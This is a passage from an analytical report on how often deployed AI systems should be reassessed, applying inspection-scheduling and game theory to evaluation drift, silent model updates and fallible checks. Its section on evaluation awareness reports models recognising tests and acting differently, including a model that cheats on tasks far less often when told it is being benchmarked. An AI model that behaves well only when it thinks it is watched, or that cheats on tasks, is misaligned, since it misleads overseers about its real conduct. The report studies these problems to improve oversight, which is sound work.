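Triggers cut the cost by 73 percent and kept about 62 percent of the accuracy that yearly retraining gained over never updating. The study doesn't assign a cost to wrong predictions, so it can't show whether saving 33 units justified the lost accuracy. The savings might not justify it for a lender with billions of dollars in loans.

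The evidence for the triggers themselves is also thin. Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger levels using the same nine years of data they tested the policy on, and a lender in 2010 would not have had that data. The confidence intervals for instability overlap, so the small advantage over yearly retraining could be due to chance. Rahman and Tabassum describe the cost of 12 as one retraining and two recalibrations, but by their own figures those add up to 7. The other 5 units may be the initial training, which they did not count in the cost of never updating.

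The policy also has a timing problem. It uses one year's loan outcomes to decide on changes for the next, but many borrowers who will eventually default have not yet done so when the decision is made. A real lender would have to act on incomplete results or wait until more of the loans had ended.

### Which signals are worth watching?

The table takes three of the last section's tests for a wear signal and applies them to signals that an AI developer could collect.

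| Signal | Comes before harm? | Tracks the claim? | Leaves time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answers to staff's own prohibited requests | Often | In part: it misses tricks that the staff don't know | Yes, if the developer can restrict access at once |
| Safeguard failures, counted by the original requirement | Yes, while other safeguards hold | Yes, for claims about that safeguard | Only if failures are frequent enough to count |
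| Capability score against an alert threshold | Yes, if the test is sensitive enough | Yes, for claims that the system lacks an ability | Only if growth stays within the assumed rate |
| Change in what users ask for | Often | Weakly: requests can change without any effect on safety | Usually |
| Errors in past predictions | No | Yes, for claims about accuracy | Little, where outcomes take years |
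| Confirmed incidents | No | Yes, once investigators know the cause | Only to prevent the next one |

None of these signals passes all three tests without a condition, and each fails in a different way. A developer whose argument claims both that its safeguards still work and that its model has not become more dangerous needs both a count of safeguard failures and a capability score, because neither can detect a change in what the other measures. Where a claim has no usable signal, such as one about a trick that nobody on the staff has thought of, the developer must rely on scheduled assessments by people who look for new ways to break the claim.

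## How quickly does an evaluation of a deployed AI system go out of date?

Scheduling those assessments requires knowing how quickly an evaluation of a deployed AI system goes out of date, which almost nobody has measured. The most direct estimate comes from *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), an October working paper about one AI agent at one firm.

### The interviewing agent

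The agent interviews job applicants by voice and video. Reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 real interviews from March to August 2026, scored each one on a nine-part checklist that included latency, audio quality and conversation structure, and flagged critical failures. The agent's index score is the average of the nine parts. The recordings came in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Two reviewers did nearly all the scoring, and a third scored 47 recordings in a single batch. The firm released new versions of the agent on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with the firm's change log.

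Esposito and Zhang both have ties to a company that would gain if evaluations went out of date quickly. The firm they studied appears to be micro1, a Silicon Valley AI company where Esposito is chief economist, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Mark Esposito*. micro1's *Cortex for Enterprises* advertises a service in which human experts evaluate a client's AI agents and re-evaluate them as models and prompts change. Zhang, whom micro1's website lists under Harvard University, wrote two other papers with Esposito in 2026. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) used data from micro1's platform. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argued that demand for human evaluation will persist even as models improve, and Ansari is micro1's founder and chief executive. The study of the interviewing agent is more cautious than a sales document would be,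 since it does not claim that evaluation improved the agent and it stresses how imprecise its main estimate is, but all its data come from one firm.

### A hidden state that drifts

Zhang and Esposito treat the agent's reliability as a hidden state that moves at random. Each score is the state plus the reviewer's severity plus noise. An evaluation narrows down where the state is, and the uncertainty then grows until the next one. If P is the variance of the firm's estimate just after an evaluation, and q is the variance that the state gains each week, the variance s weeks later is

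P + qs.

Suppose that the firm bases decisions on its estimate, and that each unit of variance costs it κ a week. Over an interval of h weeks, the average loss is κ(P + qh/2) a week. An evaluation that costs c adds c/h. If sampling error is small, P is nearly the same whatever the interval, and the total is lowest at

h* = √(2c/(κq)).

This is the square-root rule for hidden failures with κq in place of λL. Both products measure how fast the expected loss builds up after a check. In the running example, which uses invented figures, the expected loss is about $0.8 million a year one month after an assessment and $1.6 million a year after two months.

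The hidden-failure model assumes that a check leads to repair, whereas in the drift model a check restores only the firm's knowledge and leaves the agent wherever it has drifted. The drift model also penalizes an unnoticed improvement as much as an unnoticed decline of the same size. That is reasonable for a firm deciding where its engineers should work, but not for a safety argument, because an unnoticed improvement in a safeguard harms nobody.

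If each evaluation covers only a few recordings, sampling error is no longer small and the formula gives too long an interval. The firm then relies partly on earlier evaluations to interpret the latest one, and a long gap makes those earlier results less useful.

### Five weeks, with a wide range

Zhang and Esposito measure the index in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores between interviews. Leaving out the logged releases, they estimate that the agent's state moved by 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week, which makes q about 0.0074. The firm's uncertainty just after the last batch was about 0.06. Five weeks later it would be √(0.06² + 5 × 0.0074), or 0.20, equal to the largest change around a release, the one on 12 April. After about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could therefore no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. Across the 95 percent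 range for the weekly movement, this point falls between 1 and 21 weeks after the last evaluation.

The April figure of 0.20 is uncertain too. It comes from comparing two batches before the release with two after it, and its p-value is 0.008 or 0.29 depending on how one calculates the standard error. If the true change were 0.13 or 0.27, one standard error below or above the estimate, the five weeks would become about two or nine weeks respectively.

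Five weeks is not an optimal interval. Zhang and Esposito did not compute one because they observed neither the cost of a batch nor the loss from relying on an outdated estimate. They report that reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. If pay were the only cost of a batch, the firm's fortnightly schedule would be the cheapest under the formula only if an error of 0.20 in the estimate cost the firm nearly $10,000 a week. If such an error cost less, the firm should evaluate less often.

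The range matters less for choosing a schedule than its width suggests. The best interval is inversely proportional to the weekly movement, which is between 0.041 and 0.180 according to the data. If the firm knew c and κ and used the middle estimate, its schedule would cost at most about 29 percent more than the best one, wherever in that range the true movement lay. But this assumes that the agent drifts smoothly, and Zhang and Esposito found that the index did not.

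| Movement included in the estimate | Typical weekly movement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Between all batches | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
| Leaving out the three releases | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
| Leaving out the releases and late May | 0.000 | 0 to 0.151 |

Leaving out the releases raised the estimate slightly, whereas it would have fallen if they had caused most of the movement. Leaving out late May as well reduced the estimate to zero. The index moved in three steps, one around the April release, one in late May and one across the two July releases. The largest was an improvement of 0.34 between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release.

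When a system changes in steps, an evaluation stays accurate until the next step and is then suddenly wrong. This is closer to the hidden-failure model, in which the planner needs to know how often steps happen. One unexplained step in 19 weeks gives a very imprecise estimate of that rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from less than one step a decade to about 15 a year.

Critical failures changed more gradually. They rose from 2.8 percent of interviews in late March to 6.3 percent in early May, then fell to 2.5 percent by 10 August. Smooth drift describes them somewhat better than it does the index.

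### Changes missing from the log

If the firm had evaluated the agent only after logged releases, it would have done so in April and then not again until 16 July, more than six weeks after the late-May step. It would probably have credited the July release with the improvement, although the index did not change between the batches on either side of that release. It would also have missed the peak in critical failures. The late-May step happened to be an improvement, but a decline of the same size would also have been missing from the log.

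Zhang and Esposito give three possible causes. Someone may have changed a setting or a prompt that the firm keeps outside its code repository. The company that supplies the underlying model may have altered it without changing its name. Or the mix of interviews may have changed, since the share for software jobs rose from 17 percent in March to 27 percent in May. The data cannot distinguish between these causes. A developer could log settings and prompts, and could ask its supplier for a dated version of the model that stays fixed, but neither step would reveal a change in who uses the system.

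Suppliers sometimes change their AI systems without disclosing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 online language model services from ten providers. Each check requested a single token, a word or part of one, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Over more than four months, the checks detected 37 changes, or about one per service every 20 months. The true number may be higher, because the method ignored small shifts and counted a change only when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This does not show that open-weight models change more often, because the count also depends on how many of the 189 services offered them.

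A change in these probabilities means that the earlier evaluation may have tested a different model, though the system is not necessarily less safe or less accurate. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a company's compliance documents may therefore not be the one its customers are using. Because single-token checks are cheap, a developer could run them every hour and treat a detected change as an event trigger for reassessment.

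### Repeated tests of other models

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, repeatedly tested a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was supposed to stay fixed. They gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant upward or downward trend (p = 0.303).

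Within those three months, however, the scores rose and fell in cycles lasting from about nine hours to a week. The cycles accounted for 20.3 percent of the variance in the time series, and their combined swing from peak to trough was 0.139. Two assessors who tested the model at the peak and the trough could therefore disagree by 14 percent of the scale without any lasting change in the model. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use less computation when their servers are busy, but the evidence is indirect, and the expected 24-hour cycle does not appear as a separate peak. Weekly averages barely moved, so an assessor can avoid most of the problem by spreading a test over a whole week. The study covers one model and one problem, and scores on other tasks may vary more or less.

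*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) tested 16 models on about a hundred everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and reading transit maps. It ran most of them daily from 17 to 31 August 2026, at about $50 per complete run. No model improved or declined consistently, but daily scores varied enough to change the rankings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, for example, swapped places more than once, but their averages were 73 and 72 percent, so chance alone could easily explain the changes.

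In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped slightly between 26 and 27 July, two days before OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The change may explain the drop, but a slight drop is weak evidence when scores vary every day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a larger change from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023.

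Differences between successive releases are easier to see. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports 40 comparisons between one generation of an open-source chat model and the next on tests of trustworthiness. Scores shifted by an average of 8.0 percentage points, of which a rough calculation attributes about 2.2 to sampling noise, and 47.5 percent of the shifts were declines. A new release is therefore a much better reason for reassessment than a few more weeks with an unchanged model, and a developer cannot assume that the new version is no less safe than the old one.

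These studies track only a system's scores, not how often safety arguments become invalid. As in the earlier scaffolding example, a claim can become false while the model stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends evaluating agents repeatedly, partly because the databases, software tools and data formats around them change. A steady score is evidence that the model has not changed, but a developer needs separate evidence about whether its surroundings have.

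### When the evaluators change

In the raw scores, the interviewing agent's average index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who had done the scoring and smoothing out noise, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.53 from March to August.

The difference was due to a second reviewer, who joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer. In the batch of 10 August, the second reviewer scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43 percent, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The agent had improved by 0.48 since 9 May, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

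If the agent had not changed, the same change in staff would have looked like a decline of 0.34, larger than the measured effect of any release. A condition-based schedule that used the raw average could have triggered an unnecessary reassessment. A more lenient newcomer could have hidden a real decline.

Zhang and Esposito could separate differences between the reviewers from changes in the agent because the first reviewer scored recordings in every batch and the second did so in nine of the batches. They estimated the gap between the two reviewers within each shared batch, where the agent was the same for both, and removed it. A single adjustment for the whole checklist would not have been enough, because compared with the first reviewer, the second marked latency 1.40 standard deviations lower but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and flagged critical failures less often.

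The improvement also appears in the first reviewer's scores alone, at 0.124 standard deviations a month. Comparing the two reviewers would not reveal whether both had gradually become more lenient. Support tickets provide a partial check. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, but their absolute number did not fall, and some applicants who have a bad interview never complain.

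The same problem arises when an AI model does the scoring, since upgrading the model is in effect a change of reviewer. Full safety assessments are even more vulnerable to this problem, because different teams may carry them out months apart with no overlap. A developer that changes teams can ask the new team to score a sample of the old evidence before it looks at the current system. Otherwise, neither the developer nor a regulator can tell how much of a change in the results comes from the system.

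### Findings that nobody can act on

An evaluation has no value to a firm that would do the same thing whatever the result. Zhang and Esposito prove this within their model. If the firm makes the same repairs either way, it has paid for the evaluation without changing how much harm the agent does.

More repair capacity does not always make evaluation more valuable. In one of their numerical examples, an agent has two possible faults, exactly one of which is real and will cause a loss of 10. Each repair costs 1. The table shows the expected gain from repairs before subtracting the cost of the evaluation.

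| Repairs the firm can make | Gain without an evaluation | Gain with an evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Without the evaluation, the firm would have to guess which fault is real if it could make only one repair. If it can make two, it can repair both, and the evaluation saves only the cost of the unnecessary repair.

The interviewing firm received findings about every two weeks but changed its production system only three times in five months. The first two releases were 95 days apart, and critical failures peaked between them. This suggests that the firm lacked repairs rather than information, although a policy of saving up changes for a few large releases would produce the same record. The change log contains no references to evaluations. Engineers did not make more changes after reviews than expected by chance,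 but the test was too weak to rule out a connection.

Slow repairs can make frequent assessments pointless. In the running example, whose figures are invented, suppose the developer can change or restrict its system only once a year. Assessing just before that date costs $0.4 million a year, and assessing every quarter costs $1.6 million. The extra $1.2 million prevents no harm, because a break found in the first quarter keeps doing damage until the end of the year. If the developer could withdraw the affected feature as soon as it found the break, the same extra assessments would cut the expected loss from $4.3 million to $1.2 million a year.

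A finding that the developer cannot act on may still be valuable if the developer reports it to someone who can. A customer can stop using the system, and a regulator may be able to suspend its approval.

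## What if a check misses faults, or the system under test behaves differently when checked?

The intervals calculated so far for hidden failures assume that an assessment finds every break present. In practice, an assessment finds each break with some probability β, called the detection probability. If β is below one, the next assessment misses some breaks, which go on doing damage until a later one finds them.

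### Misses that happen by chance

Suppose that every assessment has the same chance of finding a break, whatever earlier assessments missed. A break waits T/2 on average for the first assessment after it. Finding it takes 1/β assessments on average, so 1/β − 1 of them miss it, and each miss adds a full interval. The mean undetected time is therefore

T/2 + T(1/β − 1) = T(1/β − 1/2).

Kaio and Osaki derived the same factor in 1988. The yearly cost becomes c/T + λLT(1/β − 1/2), and the best interval is

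T* = √(c / [λL(1/β − 1/2)]).

The table applies this to the running example, whose figures are all invented.

| Detection probability | Best interval | Mean undetected time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 months | 52 days | $2.8 million |
| 0.9 | 3.1 months | 57 days | $3.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2.0 months | 89 days | $4.9 million |
| 0.25 | 1.3 months | 137 days | $7.5 million |

If β is 0.5 and the developer still assesses every 3.4 months, the cost is $5.7 million, 15 percent more than with the best schedule. Raz, who modelled inspections subject to error while at an IBM software laboratory, also found that small changes to the interval near its optimum have little effect on cost. Poor detection does more harm than a poor schedule. A developer whose assessments find half of all breaks could pay up to about $980,000 for assessments that find 90 percent, instead of the $400,000 invented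 for this example.

Because a check can miss faults, a system can pass with a broken claim. With an assessment every two months and a β of 0.5, the chance that a claim is broken just after the system passes its first assessment is 4 percent. For this reason, the best schedule in Kaio and Osaki's model has a long first interval and shorter, equal ones after it. In their example without false alarms, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and later ones follow every 13.4. This schedule assumes that the system is known to be sound at the start. An AI system approved on an equally fallible assessment may have a broken claim from the first day, so the case for a longer first interval is weak.

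Parmigiani's *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (1996) solves a more general version of the problem. It gives the exact best schedule for tests that can miss a failure and take time to carry out, whatever the distribution of failure times. It also proves results on the schedule's uniqueness and monotonicity (whether quantities only rise or only fall) and gives algorithms for computing it. But a planner still has to supply the detection probability, which is the hard part for AI assessments.

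### Misses that repeat

The formula for T* depends on misses being independent. A smoke detector with a flat battery will miss a fire today and another tomorrow, and an AI assessment can have the same problem. The 500 requests for help with a cyberattack that staff send each week, described earlier, will not reveal a trick the staff have never heard of, however many weeks they repeat the check.

Suppose an assessment always finds half of all breaks and never finds the other half. Its detection rate is again 0.5, but checking sooner does not help it find the breaks it always misses. Only the findable breaks, a quarter of a break per year in the invented example, should affect the interval, so the best interval lengthens from 3.4 months to 4.8. If misses were instead independent from one check to the next, the best interval would shorten to 2.0 months, although the developer would measure the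 same detection rate in both cases.

The money saved on repeats is better spent on a different test. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a second assessment costs the same as the first and finds exactly the breaks that the first misses. Running each one every 4.8 months costs the developer $4.0 million a year, including losses. Running only the first every two months costs $2.9 million a year before counting the breaks it cannot find, and each of those costs another $20 million for every year it lasts. Real tests overlap, so the second would usually add less than this.

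Staff can plant known faults to find out whether an assessment misses the same faults each time. Suppose they put 40 faults into a test copy of the system and run the assessment twice. If misses are independent and β is 0.5, the first run finds about 20 faults and the second finds about 10 of the remaining 20. If misses repeat, the second run finds nothing new. This test probably overstates how well the assessment finds faults, because staff can plant only faults that they have thought of.

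Misses can also be correlated over time. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023), an employee who neglects a task leaves evidence at a random time, and an inspection reveals the neglect only if the evidence already exists. If evidence appears twice a year on average, an employee who has just passed an inspection and keeps neglecting the task has a 4 percent chance of failing another one a week later, but a 63 percent chance six months later. Repeating even a good inspection immediately therefore adds little in this case.

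### False alarms

An assessment can also report a break when there is none. If this happens with probability a, and each investigation costs k, the effective price of an assessment is about c + ak, because most assessments happen while the system is sound. The best interval grows with the square root of that price. Suppose β is 0.5, one assessment in five raises a false alarm, and each investigation costs $1 million. With these invented figures, the effective price is $600,000, the best interval rises from 2.0 to 2.4 months, and the yearly cost rises from $4.9 million to $6.0 million.

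Stricter pass marks usually raise both the detection probability β and the number of false alarms. A stricter mark is worthwhile if it lowers (c + ak)(1/β − 1/2). If the developer in the example started with a test that had no false alarms, and a stricter mark raised β from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer could accept false alarms in up to 40 percent of assessments.

In Kaio and Osaki's calculations, the first interval also lengthens from 15.1 to 24.5 units of time as the false-alarm probability rises from zero to 20 percent. Their cost figures are less credible. They give a total expected cost of 13.7 at a false-alarm probability of 10 percent, but their own inputs imply a cost of about 44 from wrongly condemning working systems alone.

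### Regular dates or random ones?

Nothing so far gives a reason for surprise inspections, because a machine part such as a bearing cannot anticipate an inspection. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, considers a person who may want a failure to stay unnoticed, such as a taxpayer who stops declaring some income. If the taxpayer knows the date of the next inspection and past evasion leaves no trace, he can start declaring it again just before the inspection and stop afterwards.

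Viscolani's remedy is a Poisson schedule. In its simplest form, the chance of an inspection is the same every day, however long ago the last one was, so nobody can predict the next. For failures unrelated to the schedule, though, random checks double the mean undetected time from T/2 to T, where T is the average gap between checks. This is because random gaps are uneven, and a failure is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

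With perfect detection, the yearly cost under random checks is c/T + λLT. In the invented example, the best average gap between checks is 2.4 months and the cost is $4.0 million a year, 41 percent more than with regular checks. A developer whose claims break only because of outside events, such as better scaffolding, would pay the extra $1.2 million a year without benefiting from the randomness.

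Random checks are worth their extra cost if someone can conceal enough of the breaks before every known check date, as in the taxpayer's case. If each concealed break lasts a year and the other invented figures stay the same, random checks become cheaper than checks on known dates once more than about one in seven breaks can be concealed.

If nobody can conceal a break, knowing the date of a check is much less useful. A person who starts cheating the day after a regular check goes undetected for one full interval, T, which is no longer than the average under a Poisson schedule with the same number of checks. However, an inspector can do better than either schedule by randomising less crudely.

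### Inspection games

Game theorists study inspections in which both sides choose their timing. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, describe a factory operator who may start polluting at any time in a fixed period, such as a year. The inspector can visit once during the year, and a perfect inspection on the last day ends the game. The operator wants to maximize the time between the start of the pollution and its discovery, and the inspector wants to minimize it.

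If the inspector always comes at mid-year, the operator can start a violation on 1 January or just after the visit and go undetected for six months. No other fixed date is better for the inspector. The operator cannot settle on a date either, because the inspector would come immediately after it. The central result of such games is that neither side has a best fixed time, so both have to choose at random.

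In the version with perfect inspections, which Diamond had solved earlier, the inspector draws a date between 1 January and about 19 August, with later dates more likely. A violation then goes undetected for 1/e of the year on average, or 134 days, compared with about 183 for the best fixed date. Rothenstein and Zamir add misses and false alarms. Without false alarms, the average undetected time in their model is e^(−β) years, where β is the probability that the inspection detects a violation. If it detects only half of all violations, the average is 0.61 years, compared with 0.67 for the best fixed date. Randomising shortens the undetected time by 26 percent when the check is perfect but by only 9 percent when it misses half of all violations. An inspector with a poor test should probably improve it before making inspection dates unpredictable.

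An inspector can publish its policy and still carry out surprise inspections. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes inspectors who move first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. For example, a regulator could publish the probability of a visit on any given day but keep the randomly drawn dates secret.

The value of surprise also depends on the purpose of the work being inspected. Ball and Knoepfle find that predictable inspections are best when the work mainly speeds up successes, as at a start-up, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents disasters, as in a bank's risk management. If someone neglects disaster prevention, the project is likely to collapse before an inspection fixed for next year, so that inspection does little to deter him. Under a random schedule, his neglect could be discovered within days.

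Safety work is like the bank example, but the case for fully random timing fails if inspections are imperfect. If they are slightly imperfect, the best policy is to wait for a period after each inspection, because an immediate repeat would reveal little, and then inspect at a random time. If inspections are imprecise enough, regular dates are best even for preventing disasters. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Relational enforcement* with a model in which the people under inspection can report their own violations. In that model, fixed dates achieve the highest possible compliance. The inspector suspends the cycle of visits while a reported violation continues, which gives people a reason to report.

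Inspectors arrive at nursing homes in the United States unannounced, but 74 percent of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used daily payroll records and patient assessments to measure effort between visits. Effort was low just after an inspection and rose as the next one became likely, and patients were more likely to die when effort was low. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* likewise reports that nearly all of the homes' responses to an inspection disappeared as soon as it was over. The homes' ratings still predicted which homes were better, although they probably overstated how good each one was.

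Gandhi and colleagues then simulated other schedules. With the same number of inspections at unpredictable times, the lives saved by inspections would rise by 10 percent, as much as from 10 percent more inspections. Regulators would have 2.7 percent less information about quality in an average week. Inspections on perfectly regular dates would save 12.9 percent fewer lives than the current system and add less than 1 percent to the information. These results come from a model fitted to the current system, and no regulator ran the experiment. They suggest that when people are inspected, the information lost through irregular timing can be small compared with the gain in effort.

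### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also behave differently during a check. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from one OpenAI training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to improve the model's abilities, and it included no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 2.0 percent of test samples for the early version and 20.6 percent for the late version.

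*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) explains that the run was part of the training of OpenAI's o3. The rise occurred on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On tests of ability, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test. But broader reasoning about grading and oversight rose on both kinds of test, and in more recent training runs as well.

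Later measurements are higher, although they come from other models and tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises an OpenAI study of six models from November. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of similar cases from real use. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

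A model's written reasoning may understate its awareness of being tested, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. The real-use records came from public sources and may differ from any company's actual traffic. The scores also measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

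Recognising a check affects detection only if it changes the system's behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. In controlled comparisons, Apollo Research found that o3's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an admittedly tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

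A drop of that size would weaken an assessment considerably. Ten runs would have a 98 percent chance of catching at least one case of cheating at a rate of 34 percent, but only a 52 percent chance at 7 percent. If the model behaved in real use as it did without the added line, the measured rate would be about a fifth of the true one. More runs would raise the chance of seeing a case, but they would also make the developer more certain of the wrong rate.

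A test can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. In the November study, all six OpenAI models did worse in a test of whether they respected warnings than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is about. Runs in which it guessed correctly succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for runs in which it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test and real cases matched only roughly, but a developer still cannot correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

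Developers publish more about how often evaluation awareness occurs than about its effects. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. The reported percentages may also be too low. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

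### Where surprise helps

Like a nursing home, an AI developer can prepare for an announced review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to select documents or influence how staff behave. In the earlier example, the time staff took to check serious flags had risen from an hour to a day. Managers could bring in extra reviewers to clear the backlog before an assessment announced for 1 June. An assessor who arrived on a random day would see the usual delay if the developer had too little notice to change it.

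Random dates do not help when the model recognises the test from its content. If artificial details in a simulated office reveal the test in March, they will reveal it in June as well. More frequent assessments with the same material therefore gain little, as with any test that cannot find the fault. The same test can also detect fewer faults in a newer model. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that one generation of models may find an environment realistic and the next may identify it as artificial. A developer therefore needs to measure how recognisable its tests are for each new model before relying on their results.

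Records of real use are a different kind of check, and the November study shows that they can contradict test results. But the models sometimes mistook real use for an evaluation, and the records contain only what users have already asked for. If no user has tried to elicit a dangerous ability, the records can't support a safety argument that the model lacks it. The developer then has to rely on tests that the model may recognise as tests, and a larger safety margin will protect the developer better than scheduling the next test earlier.

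## What happens to the models when risk does not follow a stable pattern?

Most of the intervals calculated so far assume a constant hazard rate, such as the invented 0.5 breaks a year in the running example. This is a form of stationarity, the assumption that failures follow the same law in every period. Maintenance theory also allows the hazard rate to change, but only if the planner knows in advance how it will change.

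### Schedules for a rising hazard rate

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's 1963 model already covers equipment that wears out. As before, F(t) is the probability of a failure by time t, f(t) its density, c the cost of a check and L the yearly loss from an undetected failure. If Tₖ is the date of the k-th check, each gap follows from the one before it:

Tₖ₊₁ − Tₖ = [F(Tₖ) − F(Tₖ₋₁)]/f(Tₖ) − c/L.

The planner guesses the first inspection date and calculates the rest. If a gap between inspections is longer than the one before it, the guess was too late, and if a gap is negative, the guess was too early. Chipoyera (2017) explains in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance* that the best gaps never lengthen if the failure density f meets a condition that most models of wear satisfy. In Nakagawa's example, the hazard rate rises in proportion to age. The first inspection comes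 after 205.6 units of time, and the next three gaps are 102.0, 84.7 and 75.2.

Finding the first date takes trial and error. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* avoids this by replacing the list of dates with a checking density n(t), the number of checks per year at time t. The gap between checks is then about 1/n, and a failure waits half a gap on average. While the system is sound, the expected cost per year is cn for the checks plus Lh/(2n) for undetected failures, where h is the current hazard rate. This is lowest at

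n(t) = √(L·h(t)/(2c)).

If the hazard rate changes over time, the k-th check is due when the area under n(t), the number of checks per unit time, reaches k. The gap between checks is 1/n when the hazard rate is constant, which is the square-root rule described earlier.

The shortcut is accurate after the first few checks. In Nakagawa's example, it schedules the first check at 177.8 instead of 205.6, which is 14 percent too early, but the tenth at 825.5 instead of 828.2. Kaio and Osaki tested it on a different law of wear and found that its expected cost was only 0.45 percent above the exact optimum.

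Delay-time models can also include a changing rate of defects. *Cost optimization of imperfect non-periodic inspections in a delay-time model* (Sung, 2012) gives a formula for the case where every check finds every defect. The expected number of failures between checks at tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ is the integral of λ(τ)G(tⱼ − τ) over that interval, where λ(τ) is the defect rate at time τ and G is the distribution of the delay time. Sung proposes searching for the best schedule by moving one date at a time, but solves the scheduling problem outright only for a constant defect rate, where equal intervals are best.

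All of these methods require the planner to supply the whole failure curve, including its future values.

### A hazard rate that doubles every four months

Suppose the hazard rate in the running example starts at 0.5 a year and doubles every four months. The growth rate is invented, like the other figures. Keller's gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the hazard rate, so it halves every eight months. The costs in the table are in millions of dollars a year and are calculated with the approximate formula.

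| Months since approval | Breaks per year | Best interval | Cost at the best interval | Cost if the developer keeps to 3.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.4 months | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 months | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.7 months | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.2 months | 8.0 | 12.7 |

Under Keller's density, the first year's six assessments fall at 3.0, 5.3, 7.3, 9.0, 10.4 and 11.7 months. A developer who kept to the original interval would carry out three.

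After a year, the old interval costs 59 percent more than the best one. But even the best schedule now costs $8.0 million a year, up 2.8-fold from $2.8 million. Lowering that cost would require fewer breaks, cheaper assessments or less damage per break, because changing the dates can't reduce it any further.

The 59 percent figure is an overestimate. By the end of the year, the old interval contains 1.1 expected breaks, too many for Keller's approximate formula to be accurate. With the hazard rate held at 4, the exact yearly cost is $9.4 million for the old interval and $7.4 million for the best one, so the outdated schedule costs 27 percent more. The gap is smaller than in Keller's approximation because much of the harm happens under either schedule.

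### When assessments cannot keep up

These formulas also ignore the time an assessment takes. Suppose it takes a month. In the invented example, Keller's interval shrinks to one month about 14 months after approval, or after about 42 months if the hazard rate doubles once a year instead. From then on, each scheduled assessment would start before the last one had ended.

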